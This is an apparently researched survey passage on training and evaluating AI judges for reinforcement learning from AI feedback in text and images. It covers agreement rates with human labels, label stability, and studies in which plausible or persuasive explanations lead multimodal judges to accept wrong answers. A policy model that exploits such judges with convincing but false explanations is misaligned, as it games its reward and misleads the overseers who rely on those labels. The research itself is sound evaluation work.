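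The same problem arises with images, since a vision-language model can compare two images without being able to make one. In *Multimodal Large Language Models Make Text-to-Image Generative Models Align Better*, Wu et al. (2024) trained image generators on a multimodal model's preferences and reported that these preferences generalized better than earlier scoring models based on human choices. That result compares sources of preferences. Testing the objection would require comparing preference training with training the policy to reproduce a stronger generator's images for the same prompts.

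Copying a stronger model can't explain any of the gains for the simulated robots in *RL-VLM-F*. The policy started from random parameters and received no demonstrations of how to open a drawer. The judge only compared camera images, so it produced no movements for the policy to copy.

The objection applies to prompt writers almost as it does to chatbots, because their output is text and any strong language model can write examples for them. In PRISM, most of the gain in ImageReward came before self-rewarding began. But Ji and colleagues' video prompt writer got slightly worse after imitating prompts that GPT-4o had refined, and its prompts outperformed the users' own only after it was trained on preference labels.

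### When the teacher can see

The comparison is easiest to repeat with models that answer questions about images, because a strong vision-language model can be both teacher and critic. *VLFeedback* comes closest to doing so. It uses a pool of 12 models to answer about 82,000 instructions, with at least four models answering each one. GPT-4V rates the answers for helpfulness, faithfulness to the picture and ethics, and the answer with the higher average rating in each pair is treated as preferred. Training Qwen-VL-Chat, a 7-billion-parameter model, on these pairs with DPO produces Silkie.

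The same study also trained Qwen-VL-Chat to reproduce GPT-4V's answers in the collection. Another version used DPO but ignored the ratings and always treated GPT-4V's answer as preferred. Higher scores are better on all six tests.

| Training of Qwen-VL-Chat | MME perception | MME cognition | MMHal-Bench | MM-Vet | MathVista | MMMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 1439.1 | 362.5 | 2.89 | 45.7 | 40.0 | 35.9 |
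| Supervised, on GPT-4V's answers | 1582.5 | 333.6 | 3.30 | 50.7 | 38.9 | 34.3 |
| DPO, with GPT-4V's ratings | 1539.6 | 397.1 | 3.02 | 49.9 | 42.5 | 37.4 |
| DPO, with GPT-4V's answer always preferred | 1210.0 | 248.6 | 2.76 | 45.9 | 37.7 | 32.8 |

Imitation did better on perception, on avoiding hallucinations (MMHal-Bench) and, narrowly, on the mixed tasks of MM-Vet. Feedback did better on the three tests that depend most on reasoning, where imitation made the model worse. On text, by contrast, imitation was never clearly worse than feedback. One possible reason is that a smaller model can learn the form of GPT-4V's answers without the reasoning that produced them.

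The last row is evidence that the ratings mattered. If DPO helped only by pulling the policy towards GPT-4V's answers, always preferring those answers should have worked at least as well. But a model trained that way gave detailed answers even when the instructions asked for a particular format, which badly hurt its MME score. *Silkie* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, found a smaller loss from always preferring GPT-4V's answers, but this still did worse than using the ratings on all four tests.

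This comparison is less clean than the one on text. The candidates for the rated pairs included GPT-4V's answers, which were rated highly and must often have been preferred, so the model trained on feedback also had some of the teacher's answers to learn from. If the study drew models from the pool evenly, GPT-4V answered only about a third of the instructions, which would have given the imitating model less varied training. A cleaner test would have GPT-4V answer every instruction, train one policy on those answers, and train another on GPT-4V's preferences between answers that the policy wrote itself.

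Many developers have no reason to separate learning from feedback from copying a stronger model. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* (2025), the policy describes a picture, and GPT-4V scores each sentence for hallucination and rewrites the wrong ones, changing as little as possible. If the policy describes two horses where there are three, the correction might change only the number. The policy trains on these corrections and on reference answers before DPO begins. Small corrections keep the examples close to what the policy would write, which should make them easier to learn from than a complete answer by GPT-4V. But when a system like this improves, it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from feedback.

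Song and colleagues trained vision-language models on the same pairs with DPO and with supervised fine-tuning, but only DPO used the rejected answers. DPO scored up to 4.2 points higher on questions about charts and written text, but only about 0.3 points higher on questions that mainly test knowledge. In another test, DPO with 3,000 pairs averaged 60.4, compared with 59.5 for supervised fine-tuning with 40,000 examples. These results show that a model can learn more from seeing a worse answer beside a better one than from the better answer alone, at least about details in a picture. They don't test whether a model is copying an AI judge, because no AI judge labelled the pairs.

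Results from more recent models also give some support to feedback. *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) compares GRPO with on-policy distillation from a frozen 27-billion-parameter teacher, using students of two sizes. GRPO had the higher average on text, image and video tests, and the order was the same whichever of eight models marked the answers. The best results came from a method that put the teacher's knowledge into the student's prompt and kept the reinforcement learning.

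RLAIF-V is the clearest case of a policy learning something it couldn't have copied. Yu and colleagues sampled every description from the policy itself and used the judge only to check claims. The trained policy hallucinated less often than the judge, although the judge still gave better answers overall. A developer therefore had good reason to use the judge's labels to reduce hallucinations, but training on the judge's own answers might have done more to improve answers in general.

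## How often AI labels match human ones, in text and beyond

The usual check on an AI judge is to count how often it agrees with people. The best judge that Lee and colleagues tried matched people's choices on 78% of pairs of summaries. *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025) found that Gemini 3 Pro matched them on 74% of pairs of generated images. The two studies chose their pairs differently and combined people's opinions differently, and either choice can change the result by more than four points, so the gap doesn't show that AI judges do worse on images than on text.

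### What the agreement rate measures

The agreement rate is a simple fraction:

agreement rate = pairs on which the judge and the person prefer the same output / all pairs

Lee and colleagues convert soft labels into binary choices before measuring agreement, so a label of 0.51 for summary A counts the same as one of 0.99. A judge that guesses will agree with a person on about 50% of pairs. But if people chose the longer summary in 65% of pairs, a judge that always picks the longer one, without reading either, will score 65%.

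The agreement rate also depends on the mix of easy and close pairs. Suppose a judge agrees with people on 95% of easy pairs and 60% of close ones. Its overall rate is 88% if four-fifths of the pairs are easy, and 67% if only one-fifth are. The handling of ties affects the rate too. Some researchers discard ties. Others count "equal" as a third possible answer, so random guessing matches only about a third of the time. Still others give half credit when only one of the two labels is a tie, which raises the score of a judge that often answers "equal".

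People also make mistakes. Suppose that one output in each pair really is better, that a person picks it 85% of the time and a judge 90%, and that their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.85 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.10 = 0.78

If an AI judge is right on 90% of pairs and a person on 85%, and their errors are independent, they will agree on 78% of pairs. Two people who are each right on 85% would agree on only 74.5%, so the judge agrees with a person more often than another person would. But the agreement rate would also be 78% if the person were right on 90% of pairs and the judge on 85%, so it doesn't show which of them is more accurate.

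The judge's errors may also overlap with the person's, perhaps because both favor confident prose. If the person is wrong on 15% of pairs, and the judge repeats all of those mistakes and makes its own on another 7%, the judge will agree with the person 93% of the time but pick the better output only 78% of the time.

A judge's agreement rate rises when it is compared with the majority vote of several people instead of with one person. If three people are each right on 85% of pairs and make their errors independently, their majority vote is right on 94%. The judge that is right on 90% of pairs agrees with that majority on 85% of them, compared with 78% for a single person, even though its labels haven't changed.

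### Agreement on text

Lee and colleagues measured agreement between AI and human labels on 3,000 to 4,000 pairs for each of three tasks. For summaries, they kept only pairs on which the human labeller had expressed high confidence. Their largest judge, PaLM 2 L, agreed with the human label on 78.0% of these pairs. They compare this with an earlier estimate that people agree with one another on 73% to 77% of pairs in the same dataset. The comparison probably makes the judge look better than it is, since pairs that people feel sure about tend to be easier. The other two tasks had no confidence filter, and the best results were 69.1% for helpfulness and 72.1% for harmlessness.

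Changing the prompt had modest effects on agreement. On summaries, agreement was 76.1% with a short instruction and 78.0% with detailed instructions and a request for reasoning. Asking for reasoning also helped on the other two tasks, but only when the instructions were short. Worked examples raised agreement on harmlessness from 69.4% to 72.1% and lowered it on helpfulness. On summaries, adding eight examples to the detailed instructions cut agreement from 77.4% to 69.8%. Lee and colleagues also tried ten different single examples, and none beat the prompt without one. With a few thousand pairs, each figure has a margin of error of more than a percentage point, so the smallest differences could be due to chance.

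The size of the judge mattered more. On summaries, agreement with human labels was 62.7% for the smallest version of PaLM 2, 73.8% for the middle one and 78.0% for the largest. Yet people liked the policy trained on the smallest judge's labels almost as much as the one trained on the largest judge's. Many of the smallest judge's averaged labels were probably close to 0.5, so they had little effect on training, but the agreement rate counts each one as fully right or fully wrong.

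Closer agreement with human labels still appears to produce better policies. Lee and colleagues trained two policies that differed only in how well their training labels matched human ones, and the policy with the closer match won significantly more comparisons. They caution that two policies are too few to establish a rule.

Newer experiments on these tasks don't always measure how often AI labels match human ones. In *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, He, Qu and colleagues (2026) trained policies on all three tasks with ratings from Qwen3-32B and used GPT-5.1 to compare the results. Because both the ratings and the comparisons came from models, the win rates can't show whether current AI judges agree with people more often than PaLM 2 did.

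### Agreement on images

In early 2025, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were the best AI judges of answers to questions about pictures. Each agreed with experts 72% of the time across 5,211 comparisons in *Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025).

Hu and colleagues' later benchmark extends the test to outputs that contain images. It has 1,000 pairs for each of four tasks. In the first three, a model generates an image from text, edits one or more images, or produces a sequence of text and images such as an illustrated guide. For these tasks, three annotators compare each pair, and the majority decides the label. The fourth task is visual reasoning, where a model may draw sketches as it works. The preferred answer has the correct result and reasoning that all three annotators accept. The other answer has a wrong result or reasoning that all three reject.

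Each judge sees every pair in both orders, and each verdict counts separately, so a judge that always picks the first output scores 50%.

| Judge | Image from text | Image editing | Text with images | Visual reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.4% | 74.9% | 76.4% | 79.5% | 76.3% |
| GPT-5 | 70.5% | 73.8% | 74.4% | 70.2% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.5% | 71.3% | 75.1% | 66.6% | 70.9% |
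| Qwen3-VL-32B | 64.1% | 67.3% | 70.5% | 56.6% | 64.6% |
| GPT-4o | 60.3% | 65.0% | 61.5% | 51.9% | 59.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 50.4% | 57.1% | 48.4% | 47.5% | 50.9% |

On the first three tasks, the human annotators agreed with one another 95.6% of the time. The AI judges scored about 20 points lower, partly because of how the pairs were selected. Before the human annotation, nine AI judges compared each pair in both orders, and Hu and colleagues discarded the pair if at least 90% of the verdicts were the same, which removed pairs that are easy for models. After the annotation, they discarded pairs on which people disagreed widely, had no clear preference, or tied, leaving only about half of the annotated pairs. The first step lowers the judges' scores and the second raises agreement among people, so the gap is probably smaller on ordinary training pairs.

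The first step may also affect the ranking, because GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL-7B were among the nine judges whose verdicts determined which pairs were too easy. Gemini 3 Pro and the Qwen3 models were not among the judges. Hu and colleagues argue that using nine varied judges and a high threshold keeps this bias small.

RLAIF usually compares samples from a single policy, so the most relevant figures for training are those for two outputs from the same model. Judges agree with people less often on these pairs because the differences are finer. On images generated from text, Gemini 3 Pro agreed with people on 79.7% of pairs from different models and 70.4% of pairs from the same model. For Qwen3-VL-32B, the figures were 71.0% and 59.1%. A developer who relies on the benchmark's headline score may therefore overestimate label quality.

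Agreement also varies with what the user asks for. According to the supplement to *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro agreed with people on 84.6% of edits that involved a lot of lettering, such as turning a photograph into a poster, but on only 68.5% of edits that combined several photographs. People and AI judges can both check spelling, but a combined picture may succeed in some respects and fail in others.

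Asking the same judge repeatedly hardly helps. A majority vote over nine attempts raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 71.3% to 72.5% on a sample of the pairs and did not help the Qwen3 models. Voting should have removed many of the errors if they were mostly random, so the judges seem to make the same mistakes consistently.

Agreement on these pairs predicts how well a judge chooses among finished outputs. Hu and colleagues had seven judges pick the best of eight candidates, then scored the chosen ones on separate benchmarks. The correlation between a judge's agreement and the quality of its choices was above 0.8 for every task and generator. With GPT-5 choosing, the image generator FLUX's score on a test of how well pictures match their prompts rose from 73% to 79%. This is encouraging for training, but choosing among eight outputs exploits a judge's weaknesses much less than thousands of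 policy updates do.

### Specialized scorers and newer judges

Many systems that train prompt writers use small models of human preference instead of a large general-purpose judge. Three of the most common did poorly on Hu and colleagues' image pairs. ImageReward agreed with people 54.0% of the time, HPSv2 54.7% and PickScore 58.6%. Hu and colleagues suggest that these scorers were trained on images from older generators and don't transfer well to images from recent ones. The developers of the prompt writer PRISM measured its gains partly with these scorers, which is a further reason for caution about those gains.

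Training on newer preference data can make a small judge competitive. EditReward, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on human preferences between edited images, reached 67.2% on single-image edits, up from 57.8% for the model it started from. The 8-billion-parameter judge in *RationalRewards* (2026) outperforms Gemini 2.5 Flash and comes close to GPT-5. The 9-billion-parameter judge in *Think Before You Score* (2026) beats GPT-4.1 on images generated from text.

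The largest gain came in *MJ1* (Kumar, Feng and Tang, 2026), which started with a Qwen3 model that uses 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters at a time and had scored 58.5% in Hu and colleagues' test. After supervised fine-tuning and GRPO, the model averaged 77.0%, slightly above Gemini 3 Pro. Part of the reward was for choosing the same output after the two swapped places. A developer who needs hundreds of thousands of labels may therefore not need the largest available model, although a judge trained for this kind of test may do less well on other pairs.

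Evidence is scarcer outside text and images. *Omni-Reward* states that most reward models offer limited support for video and audio, and introduces a benchmark with nine tasks across text, images, video, audio and 3D objects.

### One score can hide different weaknesses

VL-RewardBench tests judges of written answers about pictures. As the survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) explains, it covers general requests, the detection of hallucinations, and reasoning. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What Matters*, report these results:

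| Judge | General requests | Hallucinations | Reasoning | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.1% | 67.6% | 70.5% | 65.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 68.1% | 70.7% | 60.8% | 66.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 48.1% | 46.7% | 63.4% | 51.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 34.3% | 21.8% | 54.6% | 31.9% |
| VL-MDR, trained from Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 71.3% | 75.2% | 69.1% | 73.1% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet leads GPT-4o by half a point overall, but it is 19 points ahead on general requests and about 10 behind on reasoning. The overall figure also depends on how many pairs each category contains, so researchers often report a second figure that gives every category equal weight, which *BaseReward* (2025) calls macro average accuracy. Claude leads by four points on that measure.

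Most of these models are from 2024 and early 2025, so the table is a better guide to the pattern than to what current judges can do. The most striking result is on hallucinations, where Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 21.8%. Guessing would give about 50%, so the model seems to have favored the answers that people rejected. A policy trained on such labels would learn to hallucinate more.

A small model that scores low here may still recognize some of what is in the picture. In RLAIF-V, Yu and colleagues got far more accurate labels from the same kind of judge by asking it about one claim at a time. Training can help too. VL-MDR started from the same small Qwen model and was trained on about 321,000 preference pairs, some labeled by people and some by AI. It scored 75.2% on hallucinations.

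### Comparisons on a stated criterion

Developers often want a judge to compare outputs on one quality, such as sharpness, and ignore the rest. *VisionQ* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether judges can do this, using figures from computer vision papers. These papers commonly show their method's output beside those of rival methods and state which is best in some respect, such as preserving thin structures. Vu and colleagues turned 309 of these comparisons into questions with two to four pictures. They removed the methods' names, shuffled the pictures, and took the winner named in the source paper as the correct answer.

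Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of 21 judges, with 68.6%. GPT-5.5 scored 63% and Claude Opus 4.6 58%. Because many questions have more than two options, guessing would give only 32.2%. To compare such a score with one from a test of pairs, it helps to work out how far the judge gets from guessing to a perfect score:

share of the distance covered = (score − chance) / (100% − chance)

On VisionQ, Gemini 3.1 Pro covers 36.4 of the 67.8 percentage points between chance and perfect agreement with human labels, or 54%. Gemini 3 Pro covers a smaller share on pairs of generated images, where its 74.4% agreement is 24.4 points above chance out of a possible 50, or 49%.

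The judges clearly used the pictures. When Vu and colleagues replaced the pictures with blank tiles, the accuracy of the six judges they examined more closely fell to between 27% and 31%. But the criterion made little difference, since the six kept 86% to 97% of their accuracy when asked only which output was better overall. They may have been choosing the output that looked best in general, which was often also the winner on the stated criterion. In these figures the winner is always the authors' own method or a variant of it. Vu and colleagues acknowledge that a stricter test would need cases in which two criteria favour different outputs.

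If a judge gives much the same verdict whatever the criterion, its scores for lettering, composition and realism are mostly repeated measurements of general appeal. This is a problem for anyone who wants to assess those qualities separately.

Some errors came from missing information. Judges could not assess faithfulness to an original image without being given that image. Adding the original and the full wording of the question raised the scores of four of the five larger judges by 5 to 10 points. It lowered the smallest judge's score by 9 points, perhaps because that judge handled the extra image poorly.

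The authors' claims may be wrong, since they have an interest in their own method. Two people with a background in computer vision answered 126 of the questions without seeing the claims. When both gave an answer, they chose the same picture 70.5% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the authors on 80.9% of the questions where both people did, but on only 60.0% of those where at least one person chose a different picture. On ten questions, none of the 21 judges chose the authors' winner, and typically 17 of them chose the same alternative. Six of those ten were in the human study, and on four of them at least one person agreed with the judges. Some of the judges' apparent errors may therefore be cases where the authors overrated their own method.

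### How stable the human labels are

One person giving different answers to the same question is more worrying than two people disagreeing, because two people may have different tastes. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that many human labels don't record a real preference. People asked to rate something they have no opinion about usually give a number anyway, and on difficult questions they may form a view on the spot from whatever catches their attention.

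Ghafouri and colleagues checked how consistently people rate nearly identical items in two datasets. In PRISM, which is unrelated to the prompt writer of the same name, people score chatbot replies. In PluriHarms, they score how harmful a request is from 0 to 100. When the same person had rated two nearly identical items, the researchers counted a gap of 15 points or more as inconsistent, and found one in 20% of cases in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms.

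One person rated the same exchange, in which a user says "Hello" and the chatbot offers to help, 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave the maximum harm score of 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor, then gave 0 to a reworded version of the same request. The first person seems to have had no preference, since there is little to judge in a greeting. Other inconsistencies are easier to understand. One person gave a neutral answer to whether Kanye is a good role model 87 and then 54, and may have seen it as balanced the first time and evasive the second.

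Averaging over many people would remove such errors if they were random, but in PluriHarms the more consistent half of the annotators rated requests 13 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. Leaving out highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests.

Changes on that scale could greatly alter a judge's apparent accuracy even if its answers stayed the same. Suppose a judge matches 80% of the original majority verdicts. Its agreement would drop to 61.4% if all the reversed verdicts were ones it had matched, and rise to 98.6% if they were all ones it had missed. The true effect would lie between these extremes.

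It isn't clear that the filtered labels are better. Someone who rates almost every request close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so the link between consistency and severity may partly come from the scale. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model. They also accept that comparisons between two concrete outputs, especially when one is clearly better, probably reflect firmer preferences than ratings of harm do. Their evidence therefore applies more to labels for safety and values than to labels for whether a picture contains three balloons.

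### Ratings and rankings

Preferences also depend on how they are collected. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected ratings from 1 to 7 for single answers and, separately, choices between two answers, with "equal" allowed. They then converted the ratings into choices, so that an answer rated 5 beat one rated 4. The converted ratings differed from the direct choices on 58% of pairs for people and 59% for GPT-3.5.

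These figures somewhat overstate the problem because of how they treat ties. If an annotator gives two answers a 6 and then prefers one when they appear together, that counts as a disagreement, and such ties are common on a seven-point scale. But part of the difference came from what people valued. They tended to reward answers with more information when rating them one at a time, and put more weight on accuracy when comparing two.

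Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its choices, then used each to pick the best of several answers. When people evaluated the results by choosing between answers, the model trained on choices beat the starting system by 11.2 points, and the model trained on ratings beat it by 5.3. When people gave ratings instead, the margins were 4 points for the model trained on choices and 5 for the one trained on ratings. Each model did better than the other when people evaluated answers in the format it was trained on.

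So a high agreement rate on pairs doesn't guarantee good scores, or the reverse. This matters for developers who check a judge on preference pairs and then use it to score single outputs for GRPO. Average differences between ratings can also be misleading, because a judge that stays near the middle of the human range will rarely be far from any person's rating. GPT-3.5 gave most answers a 5 or 6, and its ratings differed from the average of three people's ratings by 0.9 points, compared with 1.08 for a fourth person's.

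### Which comparisons between media are fair

The gap between Lee and colleagues' 78% on summaries and Gemini 3 Pro's 74% on images does not measure the effect of moving from text to images, because the test pairs and the judges also differed. The summary pairs were ones on which one person felt confident, while the image pairs had been filtered to remove easy cases and were labelled by a majority of three. The judges were also models of different generations. The 96.7% for claim checking in RLAIF-V isn't comparable with either figure, because it counts ties generously. Scores on two image tests can differ for similar reasons. In *RubricRM* (2026), three experts relabelled pairs from an existing benchmark and kept only those on which all of them agreed with the original label, which should raise the score of any judge whose errors are mainly on disputed pairs.

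A fairer comparison changes only the medium and keeps the judge, the task and the labelling rules the same. Hu and colleagues' reasoning problems come close to this. In some pairs both answers are text, and in others both combine text with images. The table shows their average results over about 350 pairs of each kind.

| Judge | Both answers are text | Both answers include images |
|---|---|---|
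| Gemini 3 Pro | 80% | 81% |
| GPT-5 | 79% | 68% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65% | 69% |
| GPT-4.1 | 58% | 52% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 58% | 57% |

GPT-5's agreement with human labels was 11 points lower with images, too large a drop to be chance, but images made no clear difference for Gemini 3 Pro. The drop therefore seems to depend on the judge rather than being unavoidable with images. The comparison covers only reasoning problems, all of which begin with a picture, so it is weak evidence on whether paintings are harder to judge than poems.

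When only one of two answers included images, GPT-5 agreed with people 88% of the time if they preferred the answer with images, but only 39% of the time if they preferred the one without. Gemini 3 Pro had a smaller gap of 18 points. A developer training a model that can answer with or without images should check agreement on each kind of pair separately, because a single average would hide a strong preference for images.

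Another fair comparison is between an AI judge and an extra person labeling the same items. On Bansal and colleagues' text pairs, a fourth person agreed with the majority of three others 62.7% of the time, and GPT-3.5 did so 60.5% of the time, with half credit for some ties. On the 126 VisionQ questions in the human study, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the authors' winner 71.4% of the time, compared with 57.9% for the person who answered nearly all of them. Both judges did about as well as a person or better, although their raw scores were well below 80%. A developer can run the same check before training by having several people label a few hundred pairs from the policy. Repeating some pairs also measures how often each person agrees with their own earlier choice.

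## Whether multimodal judges check the image or trust the words

An agreement rate doesn't show whether the judge based its choice on the picture. If accurate answers also tend to be fluent and detailed, a judge can do well by reading the text alone. A policy trained on that judge's labels would then learn to sound right, and its mistakes would become harder to notice. Recent experiments that change only the picture or only the words find that judges do use pictures, but that plausible text often outweighs what the picture shows.

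### The same answer with and without an explanation

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, kept the picture, question and answer the same and changed only the explanation. They used 180 questions about medical images, charts, and pictures that tend to make models hallucinate. GPT-5.4 mini answered 84 correctly and 96 incorrectly. Fourteen judges then saw each picture, question and answer, without being told the correct answer, and chose one of four ratings from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct". The two lower ratings counted as rejections.

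For the plain explanation, GPT-5.4 mini wrote 80 to 100 words justifying the answer. For a chart of GDP per person, one such explanation was that Pakistan's line ended lowest and Ethiopia's just above it, so Ethiopia was second lowest. In other versions, the judge saw either the step-by-step reasoning that GPT-5.4 mini had written along with its answer or a deliberately persuasive argument. The two controls were filler text that mentioned "key visual elements" without naming any, and reasoning about a different question from the same field.

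| Text shown with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain explanation | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |
| Empty text | 45.5% | 25.1% |
| Reasoning about another question | 74.5% | 54.0% |

Even when a judge had called a wrong answer "definitely incorrect", adding a plausible explanation led it to accept the same answer 36% to 39% of the time, compared with 10% for the empty text. Cai and colleagues also tried 41 persuasion techniques, including compliments and threats, but these worked no better than a plain explanation.

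Overall accuracy hardly shows the problem. Without explanations, an average judge rejects about 41 of the 96 wrong answers and accepts about 64 of the 84 right ones. With plain explanations, it rejects about 29 wrong answers and accepts about 73 right ones. It gives about 12 fewer correct verdicts on wrong answers and 9 more on right ones, so its overall accuracy falls by less than two points.

### Telling answers apart and being ready to accept them

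Signal detection theory separates a judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones from its readiness to accept any answer. It uses a function z, which converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. A share of 50% becomes 0, and a share of 16% becomes about −1. Cai and colleagues calculate two quantities:

discrimination = z(share of wrong answers rejected) − z(share of right answers rejected)

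criterion = ½ × [z(share of wrong answers rejected) + z(share of right answers rejected)]

A judge that rejects right and wrong answers equally often has a discrimination of 0. A negative criterion means that it leans towards accepting. With the averages in the table, the calculation for no explanation is:

discrimination = −0.192 − (−0.729) = 0.54

criterion = ½ × (−0.192 − 0.729) = −0.46

With a plain explanation, it becomes:

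discrimination = −0.533 − (−1.146) = 0.61

criterion = ½ × (−0.533 − 1.146) = −0.84

The judges were already lenient and became much more so. Cai and colleagues calculated the changes for each judge separately and then averaged them. The criterion fell by 0.39, while the change in discrimination was too small to distinguish from zero.

Greater leniency doesn't affect preference labels if it applies equally to every output, because the labels depend only on the differences between outputs. But if one answer has a more convincing explanation than the other, the leniency favours that answer. Cai and colleagues had judges rate answers one at a time, so their results don't show how often this would reverse a preference. They also did not train a policy on the verdicts.

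### What the judges respond to

The two controls suggest that judges respond to whether the text supports the answer, not just to whether text is present. Empty text made them slightly stricter, while reasoning about another question made them reject more than half of the correct answers. In training, the same behavior could turn a correct answer with muddled reasoning into the rejected example.

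Cai and colleagues also replaced the pictures with blank ones for 11 of the judges. Discrimination fell in 40 of 44 combinations of judge and explanation, so the judges had been making some use of the pictures. But even when the picture was blank and the judges had nothing to check an explanation against, adding a plain explanation cut the share of wrong answers they rejected from 59.9% to 37.1%.

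Difficulty alone doesn't explain the judges' errors. On 66 to 70 easy questions, they answered correctly 93% of the time but rejected only 84% of deliberately wrong answers. Persuasive arguments lowered the rejection rate to 77%.

Visual evidence can mislead a judge as well. In a separate test with everyday scenes, 12 judges rejected 73.0% of wrong answers that came without an explanation and 57.5% of those that came with a plain one. When Cai and colleagues also drew a red box around the object that the answer named, the figure fell to 50.3%. The box showed where the object was, but not that it was the right answer.

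Two judges were exceptions on the main questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected six more of the 96 wrong answers with plain explanations than without them, and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected ten more. Gemini's criterion moved by about the same amount with the empty text, so what the explanation said made little difference. Luna became better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but it also improved with the empty text, which is harder to explain. On the everyday scenes, plain explanations lowered Luna's rejection of wrong answers from 75.0% to 70.8% and Gemini's from 92.5% to 90.8%. Explanations may therefore mislead a judge on one set of questions even if they don't on another.

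### What better instructions can do

Adding a sentence to the judges' instructions helped only a little against persuasive arguments. In a test with ten judges, such arguments lowered the share of wrong answers they rejected from 40.2% to 24.4%. Telling the judges to be conservative about accepting answers raised the share to 30.4%, and telling them to work out their own answer first raised it to 27.5%. Warning them that the explanation might bias or persuade them left it at about 25%.

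The conservative instruction also made the judges reject more right answers, raising the rate from 11.3% to 14.3%. It mostly made them stricter rather than better at telling right answers from wrong ones. It raised Gemma 3-12B's rejection of wrong answers by 22.7 points but lowered InternVL3.5-8B's by 1.0.

When six open-weight judges reasoned before giving a verdict, explanations still raised their average rating of wrong answers by 0.10 to 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.14 when they answered directly. The proprietary judges all ran at their lowest reasoning settings, so more reasoning might make them harder to mislead.

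### When the more detailed answer is wrong

Judges comparing two answers tend to favour detail. In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) removed the pictures from two collections of pairs of answers that people had labelled. GPT-4o's accuracy fell only from 66.5% to 65.5% on one collection and from 61.1% to 57.9% on the other. None of the six judges tested lost much more than four points.

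One question asks for the name of a park. The first answer correctly says the picture doesn't show the name. The second gives a name and claims it is inscribed on a bench. The judge prefers the second answer, although the same model, when asked the question directly, answers that the name can't be determined.

To see how common this was, Zou and colleagues had GPT-4o mark the more informative answer in each pair without seeing the picture. As a judge, GPT-4o agreed with people 85.3% of the time when they had preferred the more informative answer, but only 26.3% of the time, far below chance, when they had preferred the less informative one. The 59-point gap shrank to about 45 points when the two answers were similar in length, so a preference for long answers explains only part of it. GPT-4o's gap may be exaggerated because it also marked which answers were more informative, but the other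 judges had large gaps too.

The judge's overall accuracy looked respectable because people preferred the more informative answer in 68% of the pairs. That share could fall if training teaches a policy to add confident detail whether or not it is true. The more detailed answer would then be wrong more often, and the judge's labels would be less accurate.

Zou and colleagues propose BIRCH, in which the judge corrects both answers against the picture, merges them into one reference answer, and compares the original answers with it. With BIRCH, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 66.5% to 75.8% overall, and from 26.3% to 45.3% on pairs where the less informative answer was better. Having GPT-4o write a reference without seeing the two answers slightly lowered its overall accuracy, because it marked down true details that the reference had left out. BIRCH roughly doubles the time each label takes, and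 the judge can still miss a false claim when it corrects the answers.

### Seeing correctly and judging wrongly

A judge that prefers a false description may have misread the picture, or it may have read the picture correctly and relied on the description anyway. Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested which was happening by changing a visible detail in correct answers, such as a colour, number or position, while keeping the reasoning plausible. They counted an error when the judge failed to favour the original answer. They then asked the judge directly about the picture.

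Qwen2.5-VL-7B misjudged 30.5% of the pairs. In 14.0% of all pairs it also got the direct question wrong, but in 16.4% it misjudged the answers despite getting that question right. Flex-Judge, a model trained for judging, misjudged fewer pairs (23.5%), but it had answered the direct question correctly in a larger share of them. More accurate image perception would therefore fix only some of the errors.

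The judges did much better when the altered answer also contained bad reasoning, because they could then reject it from the text alone. So a test set full of badly reasoned wrong answers can make a judge appear to use the images more than it does.

### Training a judge to use the picture

Park and colleagues used their altered answers to train Flex-Judge. Each of about 3,000 examples has a correct answer, a version with a visual error, and a version with both a visual error and bad reasoning. The judge ranks the three and is trained with GRPO, using a reward based on how close its ranking is to the right order. The reward is 1 for the exact order, 2/3 if two neighbouring answers are swapped, and 0 if the order is reversed.

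Training cut the judge's errors on altered answers from 23.5% to 14.3%. Errors it made despite answering the direct question correctly fell from 14.1% to 7.6%. Its agreement with people on a general benchmark without ties rose less, from 62.3% to 64.5%. In a separate comparison, training on the same number of ordinary preference pairs produced most of the same improvement on that benchmark. The altered answers therefore seem most useful for correcting the weakness they were designed to expose.

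Kumar and colleagues start from a different explanation of why judges neglect pictures. As a model writes a long analysis, it pays less and less attention to the image, so a score at the end may depend mostly on the text. Their judge, MJ1, therefore works in a fixed order:

1. It describes the pictures.
2. It lists the claims in each answer.
3. It checks each claim against its description of the pictures.
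4. It compares the answers on criteria suited to the task.
5. It gives each answer a different score from 1 to 10.

If an answer mentions three red balloons but the judge has already noted two, the third step should reveal the conflict before the judge chooses a winner. This resembles the claim checking in RLAIF-V, except that the judge covers both answers in one long response.

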